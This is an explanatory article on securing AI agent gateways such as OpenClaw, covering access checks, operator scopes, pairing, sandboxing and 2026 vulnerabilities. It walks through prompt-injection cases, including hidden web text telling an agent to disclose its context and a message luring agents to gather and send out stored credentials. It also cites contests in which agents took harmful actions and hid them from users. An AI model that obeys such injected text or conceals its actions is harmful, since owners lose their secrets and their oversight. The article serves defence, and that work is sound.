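# Least-privilege deployment of AI agent gateways: tools, allowlists and sharing between users

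## What is an AI agent gateway, and why does its access need limiting?

An AI agent gateway is a long-running program that connects messaging services to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and lets that model use tools. A tool is any action the model can trigger through the gateway, such as running a command, opening a web page or reading a file. The user messages the agent from WhatsApp or Slack, and the agent does the work on a computer that its owner controls.

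Vendors also use the phrase for a different product. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes Tuskira's gateway, which sits between agents and the services they call. It attaches the real password or key to each permitted request, so the agent never holds it. OpenClaw and Wirken, both open-source, sit between the agent and the people who write to it. They are risky because they take in text from outside and can act on it.

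OpenClaw is much the better documented of the two. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as a relay for WhatsApp messages. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. It was renamed Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the resemblance, and OpenClaw three days later. When Steinberger announced the OpenClaw name on the project's site, he said it had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-hosting service where users star projects that interest them. The Hacker News counted 149,000 in early February, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 330,000. Stars measure attention, not installations, so the number of running gateways could be far lower. The program connects WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and other messaging services to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google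 and DeepSeek.

### Who takes part

The gateway runs on a host machine, which may be a laptop, a home server or a rented virtual server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* (as of May 2026), one gateway process on each host holds all the messaging connections. The host also stores the gateway's configuration and saved conversations, and often the keys to its owner's accounts.

An operator is a person or program that has authenticated to the gateway's control interface. Operators can change settings, read conversations and direct paired devices, and OpenClaw trusts them across the whole gateway. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* also counts anyone who can edit the gateway's files on the host as a trusted operator, even if they haven't logged in.

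A sender is anyone whose message reaches the agent through a channel, which is a connected messaging service. Senders don't need an account on the host or access to the control interface, but everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the use of those tools. A sender who can't log in to the host can therefore still ask the agent to run a command there.

The model usually runs on a provider's servers. It only receives and returns text, so it relies on the gateway to open files or send emails. The gateway can also act beyond its host through nodes, which are paired devices such as a phone or a second laptop. On a node, it can run commands, take pictures, record the screen or read the device's location.

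### One message, from arrival to reply

Suppose the owner of a small firm messages her agent on Telegram to ask whether the March invoice to the printers went out. The gateway receives the message over the connection it keeps open to Telegram and converts it into its internal format.

The gateway then checks the sender. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes pairing as the default for direct messages. The gateway sends an unknown sender a code and ignores that person until an operator approves the code. For a group chat, the gateway first checks an allowlist, a list of what it permits with everything else refused, and then checks whether the message mentions the agent. The owner paired her account long ago, so her message goes through. She is now the requester, the sender whose message started this turn. A turn is one cycle in which the model reads its context, may call tools,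 and replies.

The gateway then picks a session, which is a stored conversation. As of November 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Session management*, all direct messages share one session by default, while each group has its own and each scheduled job gets a new one. This default suits a single owner who switches between phone and laptop. If a second person can also message the agent, the model reads the first person's private messages when it answers the second, unless the operator changes the setting. The gateway finds the conversation using a label called the session key, which does not prove who sent the message.

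The gateway then assembles the context. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this includes a base prompt, instructions from any skills (folders that describe how to do a task), files from the agent's workspace, the session's history and the new message. The gateway sends all of this to the model as text. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the model then either writes a reply or returns a structured request that names a tool and its parameters. The gateway carries out the request and sends the result back to the model, which may return another request. To answer the question about the invoice, the agent might search the sent mail, open a message and check its date.

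Before it runs a tool, OpenClaw checks the parameters against the tool's schema, a formal description of what a valid request looks like. This check catches malformed requests, but a well-formed request to delete the mail folder passes it just as a request to search the folder does. A person may not see the request first either, because in OpenClaw's default setup for a single trusted operator, commands on the host run without an approval prompt. The chain can also be long, since each attempt by a model has a default time limit of 48 hours.

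Finally the gateway sends the answer back through Telegram and saves the exchange in the session, where later turns will read it again.

The sender check happened once, at the start, and determined only who could trigger the agent. Much of the text the model read afterwards came from other people, such as the printers' emails or a message quoted in a group. OpenClaw has a separate setting for quoted messages and thread history, which by default lets them through even when their writers are not on the allowlist. An operator can tighten that setting, but it doesn't cover web pages and email bodies, which reach the model through tools.

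### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. An agent that tells customers a shop's opening hours needs to read one document and send replies. It doesn't need a shell, the text interface through which a program can run almost any command on a computer. With a shell, one bad turn by the agent could affect the whole machine.

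The same paper argues for fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless someone has granted it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A legitimate user left off an allowlist cannot get in and soon complains, but if an administrator leaves a dangerous item off a denylist, the access stays open and quite possibly nobody notices.

OpenClaw follows this principle in limiting who can reach the agent, but much less in limiting what the agent can do. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, in November 2026 an ordinary installation accepted connections only from its own host, most channels used pairing for strangers, and groups had to be on an allowlist. There were exceptions, including container images, which accepted connections more widely. The project advises that an operator who keeps these defaults is in good shape, which is fair with regard to who can reach the agent. But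 commands run on the host without a prompt, and the operator has to switch on the sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps tools apart from the host.

According to Help Net Security's *Wirken* (2026), the Wirken gateway runs shell commands in a short-lived container with no network access, and does not run them if that container is unavailable. An operator can turn this sandbox off, in which case the gateway prints a warning at startup.

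The other old idea comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. One of them gave the name of the billing file, which he had no right to alter, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that has authority of its own and is led to use it for someone who lacks it.

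An agent that reads strangers' text fits this description closely. The gateway holds the owner's files, accounts and keys. Someone who writes a web page has none of these, but the page's text enters the same context as the owner's request and can influence which tool the model requests next. Hardy's remedy was to have the user supply a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would write the debugging output with the user's rights and fail if the user named the billing file. That works because the compiler can identify which argument came from the user. The agent is, if anything, in a worse position than the compiler, because a language model receives the owner's request and the web page as one run of text, with no permissions attached.

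### Why the model cannot be relied on to refuse

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that gets it to follow someone other than its rightful user. An attacker can type the text into a chat or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it where the agent will find it. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a web page containing hidden text that tells it to disclose its context. If the model treats that text as an instruction, it follows the text instead of the user's request for the rest of the turn. Indirect prompt injection is therefore a risk even when only the owner can message the agent.

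Developers try to help the model distinguish untrusted content from instructions it should follow. OpenClaw puts markers around outside content to label it as untrusted, but the markers are only more text, so they work only if the model heeds them. OpenClaw also removes character sequences that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn, which prevents outside content from using them to pose as another speaker. Wirken has a detector for injected instructions, but it only flags suspicious input and doesn't block it.

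Newer models resist prompt injection better. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user, so these rates exclude harmful actions that the agent didn't hide. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

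An attacker can try more than once, so even a 0.5% success rate matters. If every attempt were independent, a hundred attempts at that rate would give about a 39% chance of at least one success, and eight attempts at 8.5% would give slightly better than even odds. Real attempts are not independent. Sending the same failed message again probably gains little, but an attacker who studies the failures can do far better. OpenClaw's maintainers cite published success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt. These figures are second-hand and come from different experiments, so they don't give a probability for any particular gateway. They are still enough to rule out relying only on the model's refusal to protect the owner's keys from a stranger's text.

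### Identity first, scope next, model last

OpenClaw's maintainers put identity first in their defences, then scope, then the model. Identity means deciding who can talk to the agent. Scope means deciding where it can act, through its list of tools, sandboxing, device permissions and the groups it answers in. They assume that someone will manipulate the model, so they try to limit the damage that can follow. In their experience, most failures happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," without any clever exploit.

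In their guidance on prompt injection, they call the choice of model the "first and cheapest layer", which seems to contradict "model last". The two are compatible if "first" means the easiest step to take and "last" means the one to rely on least. They also advise operators in the same guidance to keep hard limits for any damage they could not accept.

To see what each layer contributes, suppose two agents using the same model receive a message saying that their owner has changed support companies and that they must collect the saved passwords and access keys and send them to an outside address. In both cases, the model tries to comply.

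The first agent can only reply. It has no tool for searching the disk and no stored credentials in its context, so it may invent passwords or say it has none. It can still do harm by repeating what is in its context, which in a shared session could include another person's private messages, but it can't reveal anything the model hasn't already received.

The second agent has a shell and stored credentials, so the same message can make it search the owner's files and send the credentials to the attacker, without an approval prompt if the operator kept OpenClaw's default. Shutting down the gateway afterwards does not undo the loss, because the credentials work from anywhere until the owner revokes each one. Li, Li and Li (2026) draw the same contrast in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, writing that malicious content may corrupt an answer in a text-only system, while in an agent with tools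 it can redirect a privileged process towards retrieving secrets and moving data. They argue from the design of such systems and report no experiment, but one is hardly needed, because the first agent has no means of doing what the second can do.

An identity check stops the message if a stranger sends it directly, because pairing holds it back before the model sees it. The check doesn't stop the same words on a web page that the owner has asked the agent to read, because the request came from an approved sender.

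Limits on scope still apply in that case. Help Net Security reports that Tuskira's gateway checks the agent's permissions at each call, so an agent tricked into calling a tool it was never shown is still refused. Wirken keeps credentials in an encrypted vault that neither the agent nor the model can reach, and its sandboxed shell has no network connection, so the shell can't send data out. Data could still leave through the client that connects to the model or through MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer the agent further tools, because both make their own outbound connections.

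## What can an authenticated operator do?

The sender check, the tool list, the sandbox and the approval prompts are all settings, and an operator with full rights can change them. If that operator opens direct messages to everyone, the gateway will accept messages from anyone. No later check catches this, because the later checks read the same settings. Every other restriction on a gateway therefore depends on who its operators are.

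Anyone who can edit the gateway's files is also an operator, and that group can be larger than the owner expects. OpenClaw keeps its configuration in openclaw.json, in a folder that also holds its saved state. The host's administrators can change both, and so can any program running under the gateway's user account, unless something confines it. Read access to the folder is dangerous too because, according to OpenClaw's *Node pairing*, a database there holds the records and tokens of paired devices. Running a second gateway under the same account doesn't solve the problem. OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* warns that its credentials and state are still exposed to other agents running as that user.

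A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts on which everything else depends. For a gateway, this includes the host, the account the gateway runs under, the configuration and state files, and any plugins, because they run inside the gateway's process. Giving the gateway its own user account and preventing other ordinary accounts from reading its folder takes little effort and keeps the base small.

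### Shared secrets, proxies and paired devices

A client is any program that connects to the gateway's control interface, such as the command line, the browser dashboard, a phone app or a script. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* (as of September 2026) describes several ways for a client to prove that it may connect.

The simplest credential is a shared secret, a token or password that the owner sets in the configuration and copies to each client. It proves only that a client has the secret, so the gateway can't distinguish the owner's laptop from a forgotten script that contains a copy. To revoke the secret for one client, the owner has to change it for all of them.

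A team that wants to use its existing login can run the gateway in trusted-proxy mode, where a separate server in front of the gateway handles the login and adds the user's name to each request in a header. The gateway accepts the name without verifying it if the request comes from an address on its list of proxies, so anyone who can send requests from a listed address without logging in can claim to be someone else. OpenClaw therefore tells operators to close the gateway's port to everything except the proxy, and to make the proxy overwrite any identity headers that clients send. The gateway also refuses to start in this mode if a shared token is configured, because the token would let callers on the same host bypass the login.

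In this mode, the setting that restricts access to named users is optional, and if the operator leaves it empty, everyone the proxy authenticates gets in. OpenClaw's audit command reports the mode as a critical finding even when it is set up correctly, to remind the operator how much depends on the proxy.

OpenClaw also has a mode with no authentication, meant for private networks where something else has already checked who is connecting. In that mode, anyone who can reach the port is an operator.

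Pairing gives each client its own identity. Each device holds a cryptographic key pair, and its identifier comes from the public key. When the device connects, the gateway sends a fresh random value, which the device signs with its private key. After someone approves a new device, the gateway issues it a token tied to that device, its role and the approved permissions. The owner can then revoke a lost phone's access without affecting the laptop's.

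However, a person doesn't always see the request. As of November 2026, OpenClaw silently approved trusted connections from the host itself, including requests for a new role or wider permissions. It also treated a connection through an SSH tunnel as local, because the tunnel ends on the host. (SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote computer.) The maintainers' reason is that someone with ordinary SSH access can already read the shared token. That reasoning holds for a full login, but not for an SSH key that permits only forwarding or for a Mac that several people use. In those cases, the operator can turn off OpenClaw's autoApproveLocal setting to restore the approval step.

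### Operators and nodes

Every client connects in one of two roles, operator or node. Operators control the gateway, while nodes offer commands that the gateway can run on their machines. A node can't call operator methods, so a compromised phone paired only as a node can't directly change the gateway's settings.

A gateway has much more power over a paired node than the node has over the gateway. If someone pairs a Mac as a node, the gateway can run commands on it, which OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* (as of October 2026) calls remote code execution. The person who pairs the Mac is trusting the gateway's operators with it. The gateway's list of permitted node commands and the Mac's approval settings still apply, but by default the Mac's settings let commands run without a prompt, and pairing doesn't add a prompt for each command.

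OpenClaw separates permission for a node to connect from approval of the commands it offers. After admitting a node, the gateway compares the commands it declares with those already approved, and blocks any new ones until somebody approves them. If the node later declares more commands, it needs approval again, but its earlier commands keep working.

Pairing also has two shortcuts. In the first, which is on by default, the gateway logs in to the new machine over SSH, reads the device's key there and compares it with the key in the request. A match shows that the gateway's account can already log in to that machine, so pairing adds less new power than it might seem to. The second is a setup link that an administrator creates for a device. Its token works once and expires after ten minutes, but using it approves both the device and its first set of commands, including the one that runs programs.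 It is safer to tighten the machine's own approval settings before pasting such a link.

### The scopes

Within the operator role, scopes limit what a client can do after it connects. The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* listed six:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| operator.read | See status, lists, logs and saved conversations |
| operator.write | Send messages, invoke tools, relay ordinary commands to nodes; includes read |
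| operator.admin | Change the configuration, install updates, give high-risk approvals; includes every other scope |
| operator.pairing | List, approve, reject and remove devices and nodes |
| operator.approvals | Decide requests to run commands, and requests from plugins |
| operator.talk.secrets | Read the voice feature's configuration, including its secrets |

By the end of October, OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* listed ten scopes. The additions cover answering an agent's questions, running voice sessions, and reading or writing conversations without general access to the gateway. The conversation scopes mainly serve teams that give each colleague a named role.

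Some of these scopes grant more power than their names suggest. A client with only operator.read can change little beyond its user's own profile and GitHub connection, but it can read the private messages people have sent the agent and much of what the agent's tools returned. OpenClaw states that this scope isn't a privacy boundary between people.

The separation between write and admin is even weaker when the agent has a shell. A client with operator.write can send the agent a message, and the agent's commands run on the machine that stores openclaw.json, by default without an approval prompt. If the gateway's account can edit that file, a client without permission to change the configuration may be able to have the agent do it. The separation is meaningful only if the operator also confines or removes the shell.

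Approval rights call for the same caution. PraisonAI, another agent framework with a gateway, documented five scopes as of June 2026 and warns in its guidance that the approvals scope is effectively remote command execution. A person who can approve any command only needs an agent to propose the one they want.

### A scope is only the first check

Each method on the control interface requires a scope, and the gateway refuses a request from a client that lacks it. The gateway then checks some requests more strictly, based on what they would change. For example, any client with operator.write can send a chat message, but a message containing the command to change a setting also needs operator.admin.

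The most important of these checks prevents an operator from approving a device for a scope she doesn't hold. Suppose a helpdesk worker signs in through a trusted proxy with only operator.pairing and operator.read. She can approve a colleague's tablet that asks for operator.read, but the gateway refuses her approval if another device asks for operator.admin. Without this check, she could gain full rights by approving a second device of her own with operator.admin. If she connected with a paired device's token instead of through the proxy, she could approve requests only for that same device, because she lacks operator.admin.

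The rules for nodes are stricter. Admitting any device in the node role requires operator.admin. Approving the commands a node offers requires operator.pairing, plus operator.write if the commands are ordinary or operator.admin if they can run programs. If the node offers no commands, operator.pairing is enough. By October 2026, commands that relay a browser, list folders, or read and change the node's own approval settings also needed admin approval.

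These checks have failed in practice. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, OpenClaw before version 2026.3.22 let someone with only pairing rights approve a device for wider scopes than their own. The entry rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10. A version numbered six days later fixed a chat command that didn't enforce the same rule. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), the command didn't pass the caller's scopes to the approval check, so a person with pairing rights could again approve a device for admin. This flaw scored 9.4 and is described in the title of GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) as "reopened device pairing escalation".

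Other advisories from the same year describe much the same mistake:

- GitLab's *GHSA-jf6w-m8jw-jfxc* (2026) reports that clients with write scope could reset a session through an agent request, although the direct method required admin.
- OSV's *GHSA-94pw-c6m8-p9p9* describes a chat command that let such clients change who could message the agent, although the gateway refused them the equivalent configuration change.
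- In OSV's *CVE-2026-35657* (2026), a web route for reading saved conversations skipped the check for read scope.
- GitLab's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* (2026) concerns chat requests that the gateway could treat as commands from an outside channel, which let them past checks for approval and admin rights. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.18.

These flaws matter mostly to an operator who gave somebody a narrow scope and relied on it. A single owner whose devices all hold full rights loses little from any of them, because none of those devices has limits to escape. Most of the flaws required a caller who already had some access, and the list is also longer because a popular open-source project attracts people who look for flaws. OpenClaw now applies some of the stricter rules earlier. For example, the gateway determines from a request's contents that resetting a session needs admin before it runs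 any of the code for that request. Even so, the maintainers describe scopes as guardrails inside one trusted group and recommend separate gateways for strong separation. Scopes are good for limiting accidents and the damage from a lost device, but they are a poor defence against a colleague who is trying to bypass them.

### Two kinds of "read-only" dashboard

Suppose a small firm wants an office screen that shows whether the agent is running and what it is working on. Nobody should be able to control the agent from this screen.

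In the careful version, the owner pairs the screen as a separate device and approves only operator.read. The gateway records this limit for the device. Someone who steals the screen's token can still read conversations and logs, but can't send messages, change settings or approve other devices. If a remote client reconnects and asks for more access, the owner gets a request to consider. The owner should be careful about running the dashboard on the gateway's host or through an SSH tunnel, because the gateway silently approves local requests.

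Even this version shows more than the firm wanted, because operator.read includes conversations and none of OpenClaw's ten scopes covers status alone. If visitors can see the screen, what the dashboard displays matters as much as its scope.

As of November 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API*, a client that calls the gateway's tools over HTTP with the shared token or password receives six default scopes, including operator.admin, whatever scopes it declares. For example, a developer who copies the shared token into a script and adds a header declaring only operator.read still receives all six. The same applies to the interfaces that imitate OpenAI's API and to the one for conversation history. OpenClaw also treats tool calls made this way as coming from the gateway's owner.

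So only the script's own code keeps it read-only. Anyone who copies the token out of it can write another script that makes changes.

Ignoring the header is intentional, though it looks like a bug and the maintainers have had to explain it. A reasonable argument for this design is that the client writes the header, so someone who stole the token could leave it out. Honouring the header would protect against a programming mistake but wouldn't limit what a stolen token could do. Still, it may be unwise to accept a restriction and silently discard it. The developer would have learned from a refusal, or at least a warning, that her dashboard had administrator access.

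By default, OpenClaw blocks twelve tools on its direct tool interface, including the shell, file deletion, scheduled jobs and commands to nodes. This limits what someone with a stolen token can do through that interface, but it doesn't make the token read-only. Other tools remain available, and the holder can also send requests to the agent through the OpenAI-compatible interfaces, and the agent can then use its own tools.

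A trusted proxy gives more control because OpenClaw then honours the scope header on HTTP requests. If the header is missing, though, the request gets the full default scopes, including admin. The proxy should therefore set the header on every request from the dashboard, replacing any value the client sent.

PraisonAI attaches scopes to the token instead. The operator creates one token for viewers and another for administrators, and lists each token's scopes in the gateway's configuration. The server looks up the token's scopes there, so the script doesn't have to declare them. This design is better for a dashboard, but it works only if the operator writes the list. Without a list, every authenticated client receives every scope, as a holder of OpenClaw's shared token does over HTTP.

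### Why the model must not act as an operator

The model works from inside the gateway, and although it isn't an operator, some of its tools reach the same functions that operators use. If those tools ran with the gateway's full authority, anyone who could persuade the model would in effect hold operator.admin. People on the sender allowlist could then use the model to change that list.

OpenClaw tries to prevent this by checking the tools' requests as well. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* (as of August 2026) describes requests from agent tools as keeping their own scopes and approval authority when they pass through the gateway. It also reserves some tools for the owner, so that the agent gets them only when the requester is someone the gateway recognises as its owner. Three matter most:

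- The gateway tool reads the configuration, which can reveal secrets and the layout of the host. It can also install updates and restart the gateway.
- The cron tool creates scheduled jobs, which go on running after the conversation that created them has ended.
- The nodes tool relays commands to paired machines.

A friend who is allowed to message the agent shouldn't be able to obtain any of these by asking nicely.

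This separation has had gaps. OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026) reports that in certain direct-message sessions, senders who were not the owner could reach more of the gateway tool than intended. Some internal calls had broad default scopes, and the owner check relied on inconsistent matching of tool names. In version 2026.2.19, the maintainers moved the check to one place and marked the restricted tools explicitly. Vulners' *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* describes a related failure, in which clients with write scope reached the gateway and cron tools by starting an agent run.

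Even a correct owner check has the same limit as the sender check. When the owner asks the agent to summarise a web page, the owner-only tools are available for the whole turn, and text on the page may cause the model to use them. OpenClaw therefore recommends that agents handling untrusted content have no access to the gateway and cron tools, or to the tools for starting other agents and messaging other sessions. An owner who wants scheduled jobs can set them up from the command line or keep a separate agent for them.

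OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* and an earlier advisory reported gaps in the guard on configuration writes through the gateway tool. By October 2026 the tool could no longer write the configuration at all. An agent with an unconfined shell under the gateway's account may still be able to edit the configuration file, and an owner-only label on another tool will not prevent that.

### Keeping operator access small

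Most households and small firms should have one operator. Anyone who only wants to talk to the agent can be a sender instead.

The owner's devices should each have separate credentials. Pairing the laptop, the phone and any script individually lets the shared token stay on the host, where fewer people and programs can copy it. OpenClaw's built-in setup code for phones already works this way, since the operator token it issues includes neither admin rights nor the right to change pairings. The shared token is best kept for tools that can't use anything else, and each of those tools counts as a full administrator.

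Admin scope can be granted less often than it usually is. Day-to-day use needs read and write, and configuration changes can wait until the owner is at the host. Behind a trusted proxy, the owner can also grant admin to a named person for the length of a connection, without recording it on their device. Automatic device approval is best avoided with operator.admin on its list, because it lets everyone who passes the company login obtain full control. Even a client that requests no particular scope receives admin. OpenClaw leaves automatic approval off by default and flags this use of it as critical.

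Withdrawing access takes more steps than granting it, which matters most after a theft or when a colleague leaves on bad terms. If someone used a trusted proxy and also paired a laptop, removing their name from the gateway's list of users isn't enough, because the laptop's token gives separate access. Cancelling the setup link used to pair the laptop doesn't unpair it. The owner should block the account at the proxy, remove the name, remove the paired device, and check that no connection is still open.

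Someone with admin rights should do this work. Without those rights, an operator who connects with a paired device's token can revoke only that device's operator token. Other operators without admin rights can't revoke a token with wider scopes than their own, so a helpdesk worker with pairing rights can't revoke the admin token on a manager's stolen phone. The owner should also check scheduled jobs and recent configuration changes, since a job the departed colleague created may keep running after they lose access. If the colleague ever saw the shared token, the owner must replace it, then update every client that still uses the old one.

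## How do outsiders gain operator access?

To become an operator, an outsider normally needs a connection to the gateway's control interface and a credential it accepts. Owners usually try to prevent the connection by having the gateway accept connections only from its own machine. Twice in early 2026, researchers found that a web page open in the owner's browser could get around this restriction.

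### Where the gateway listens

A program that accepts network connections listens on a port, a number that distinguishes it from other programs on the same machine. OpenClaw uses port 18789 unless the operator changes it. The address the gateway binds to determines where connections can come from. If it binds to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it binds to 0.0.0.0, it listens on all the machine's network interfaces. Anyone on the same home or café network as a laptop can then try to connect to it. On a rented server with a public address, anyone on the internet can try, unless a firewall blocks them.

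Accounts from February 2026 disagree about which network interfaces OpenClaw listened on by default. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* repeats a claim by SecurityScorecard, a security rating firm, that it listened on all of them. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the default was localhost, another name for loopback.

The gateway's default binding depends on how the owner installed it. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) checked the code of version 2026.2.6-3 and found that an ordinary installation used loopback, while the Docker Compose file, which runs the gateway in a container, used the wider binding. This was still true in October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*. SecurityScorecard may also have been right about some older releases, since the analysis didn't check their code and acknowledges that they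 may have been more permissive.

A gateway in a container has to listen on more than loopback, because loopback there reaches only the container itself, and other machines and usually even the host couldn't connect. Its exposure then depends mostly on which ports the operator publishes. Docker forwards published ports through its own rules, so blocking a port with UFW, a common Linux firewall tool, may leave it open. OpenClaw advises putting the restriction in the rules that Docker checks first, doing the same for IPv6, and then scanning the server from outside.

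OpenClaw won't start on any address other than loopback unless authentication is configured, and on 26 January 2026 the project tightened that check to require an actual token or password. The February analysis describes skipping authentication on loopback as a deliberate choice, because the design treated the local machine as trusted. By October, the gateway required a credential on loopback too, and the setup program generated one.

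A gateway that outsiders can reach carries some risk even if it requires a login. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw that let people who could reach a public gateway write text into its logs. The agent reads those logs when it troubleshoots, so the text could have served as a prompt injection. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13.

### How a web page reaches a loopback gateway

Loopback keeps other machines out, but the owner often runs a browser on the gateway's machine, and that browser runs code from every site the owner visits. Browsers limit what one site's code can do with another site's data, but those limits don't stop a page from opening a WebSocket, the kind of long-lived connection the gateway uses, to a port on the same machine. The browser sends an Origin header naming the site that opened the connection, but the server has to check it.

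CVE-2026-25253 was a flaw in the Control UI, OpenClaw's browser dashboard. A link to the dashboard could include the address of the gateway to connect to, and the developers had assumed that this address was safe. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), the dashboard connected as soon as it loaded and sent its stored token to the gateway. An owner who opened a link naming an attacker's server therefore gave the attacker their token.

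An attacker on another machine can't connect directly to a loopback gateway, even with the token. But as The Hacker News explains, the gateway didn't check the Origin header, so the attacker's web page could connect through the owner's browser. The flaw therefore affected even gateways that internet scans couldn't find.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected. OpenClaw released that version on 30 January 2026, and the dashboard now prompts the user to confirm a new gateway address. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, judged the technical impact "total" but the attack not automatable, according to GCVE (2026). That is probably because the attacker has to get someone to open a link or page.

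Mav Levin of the security firm depthfirst, who discovered the flaw, pointed out that the stolen token had admin and approval scopes, so its holder could turn off the approval prompts and move commands from the sandbox to the host. Levin told The Hacker News that these defences were "designed to contain malicious actions of an LLM", and that users might wrongly expect them to limit this attack too.

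Any limit on a hostile operator therefore has to be outside the gateway's control. Microsoft's security researchers, quoted by The Hacker News, advise against running OpenClaw on an ordinary workstation. They recommend a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with its own low-privilege credentials and no sensitive data. Someone who takes over such a gateway can still use the agent's accounts, but can't reach the owner's other files.

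### ClawJacked

Oasis Security published the second attack, later nicknamed ClawJacked, on 26 February 2026. OpenClaw had treated connections from the local machine as coming from the owner's own software, so it exempted them from its limit on password guesses and approved new local devices without asking anyone. A hostile web page could exploit both exemptions because its connection also came from the local machine.

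In the researchers' tests, code in a browser guessed hundreds of passwords a second, and the gateway did not slow or log failed attempts. Oasis Security says an attacker at that speed could try a list of common passwords in less than a second and a large dictionary in minutes. The researchers then used an unrelated website to take over an agent without the user seeing any sign of it. OpenClaw's maintainers classed the flaw as high severity and fixed it within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25, released on 26 February.

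Oasis Security also says, too broadly, that any website could take full control of a developer's agent. Its demonstration depended on guessing a password that a person had chosen. At 500 guesses a second, trying every combination of eight random lower-case letters would take about 13 years, and OpenClaw's generated tokens are far longer. An owner who kept a generated token was safe from this guessing, but not from CVE-2026-25253, which leaked the token.

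The February analysis had already dismissed a complaint about unauthenticated admin access from localhost as a design choice, on the grounds that an attack would need a separate flaw on the same host. ClawJacked showed that an ordinary browser could give a stranger's code that trusted local access, at least where a password was weak.

The analysis also rejected a claim that tokens could leak through browser history. In March, CVELogic's *OpenClaw's dashboard leaked gateway auth material via browser URL/query and localStorage* (2026) reported that the Mac dashboard had been putting the token and the shared password into web addresses. Version 2026.3.7 fixed this and stopped the dashboard from keeping tokens in the browser's permanent storage. The analysis found none of 59 outside claims about OpenClaw exploitable in the code it checked, but these two reports are reason to give that finding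 less weight.

A mistake much like CVE-2026-25253 turned up in July. In both cases, the software sent a credential to a destination that someone untrusted could influence. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a messaging feature that could send the gateway's credentials to an address chosen by the model. The address had to be on the local machine, so an attacker would also have needed a program listening there.

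### How many gateways are exposed?

SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for OpenClaw dashboards in February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the scan found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, and that 12,812 of them were open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the host.

The first search, by page title, found 24,034 instances. The larger total came from a search for the dashboard's favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, so the better method probably explains some of the growth during the study. Techzine reports that only 23,505 instances showed an active control panel. The scan counted dashboards that responded, many of which may still have required a password.

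Press reports also say that 63% of observed deployments were vulnerable. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) puts this figure beside the 12,812 instances as if they belonged together, but they don't fit:

| Total used | Share represented by 12,812 |
|---|---|
| 40,214 instances | 32% |
| 28,663 addresses | 45% |
| 23,505 active panels | 55% |

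If 12,812 were 63% of the total, the total would be about 20,300, which matches none of the published counts. SecurityScorecard linked 1,493 instances to known vulnerabilities and 549 to earlier breaches. Adding these to the 12,812 gives 14,854, or 63.2% of the active panels. If the firm calculated the figure this way, it treated past breaches as vulnerabilities and may have counted some instances twice. The match could also be a coincidence, because dividing a later count of 15,200 vulnerable instances by the initial 24,034 also gives 63.2%.

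The 35.4% figure in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* is better to use than the 63%, because it matches HEAL Security's figures of 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses.

"Vulnerable" in that percentage doesn't mean a stranger could take over the gateway just by connecting to it. The three flaws SecurityScorecard cited were CVE-2026-25253, which requires a victim to open a link or page; a flaw in how the Mac app handled project paths; and an escape from the Docker sandbox. Jeremy Turner, the firm's head of threat research, called the exposures an "open door", which is stronger than those descriptions support.

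According to the *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, 78% of the exposed dashboards in the scan still carried the Clawdbot or Moltbot name. If those names are a fairly reliable sign of the software version, most of the dashboards lacked the fix for CVE-2026-25253, a larger share than either of SecurityScorecard's percentages.

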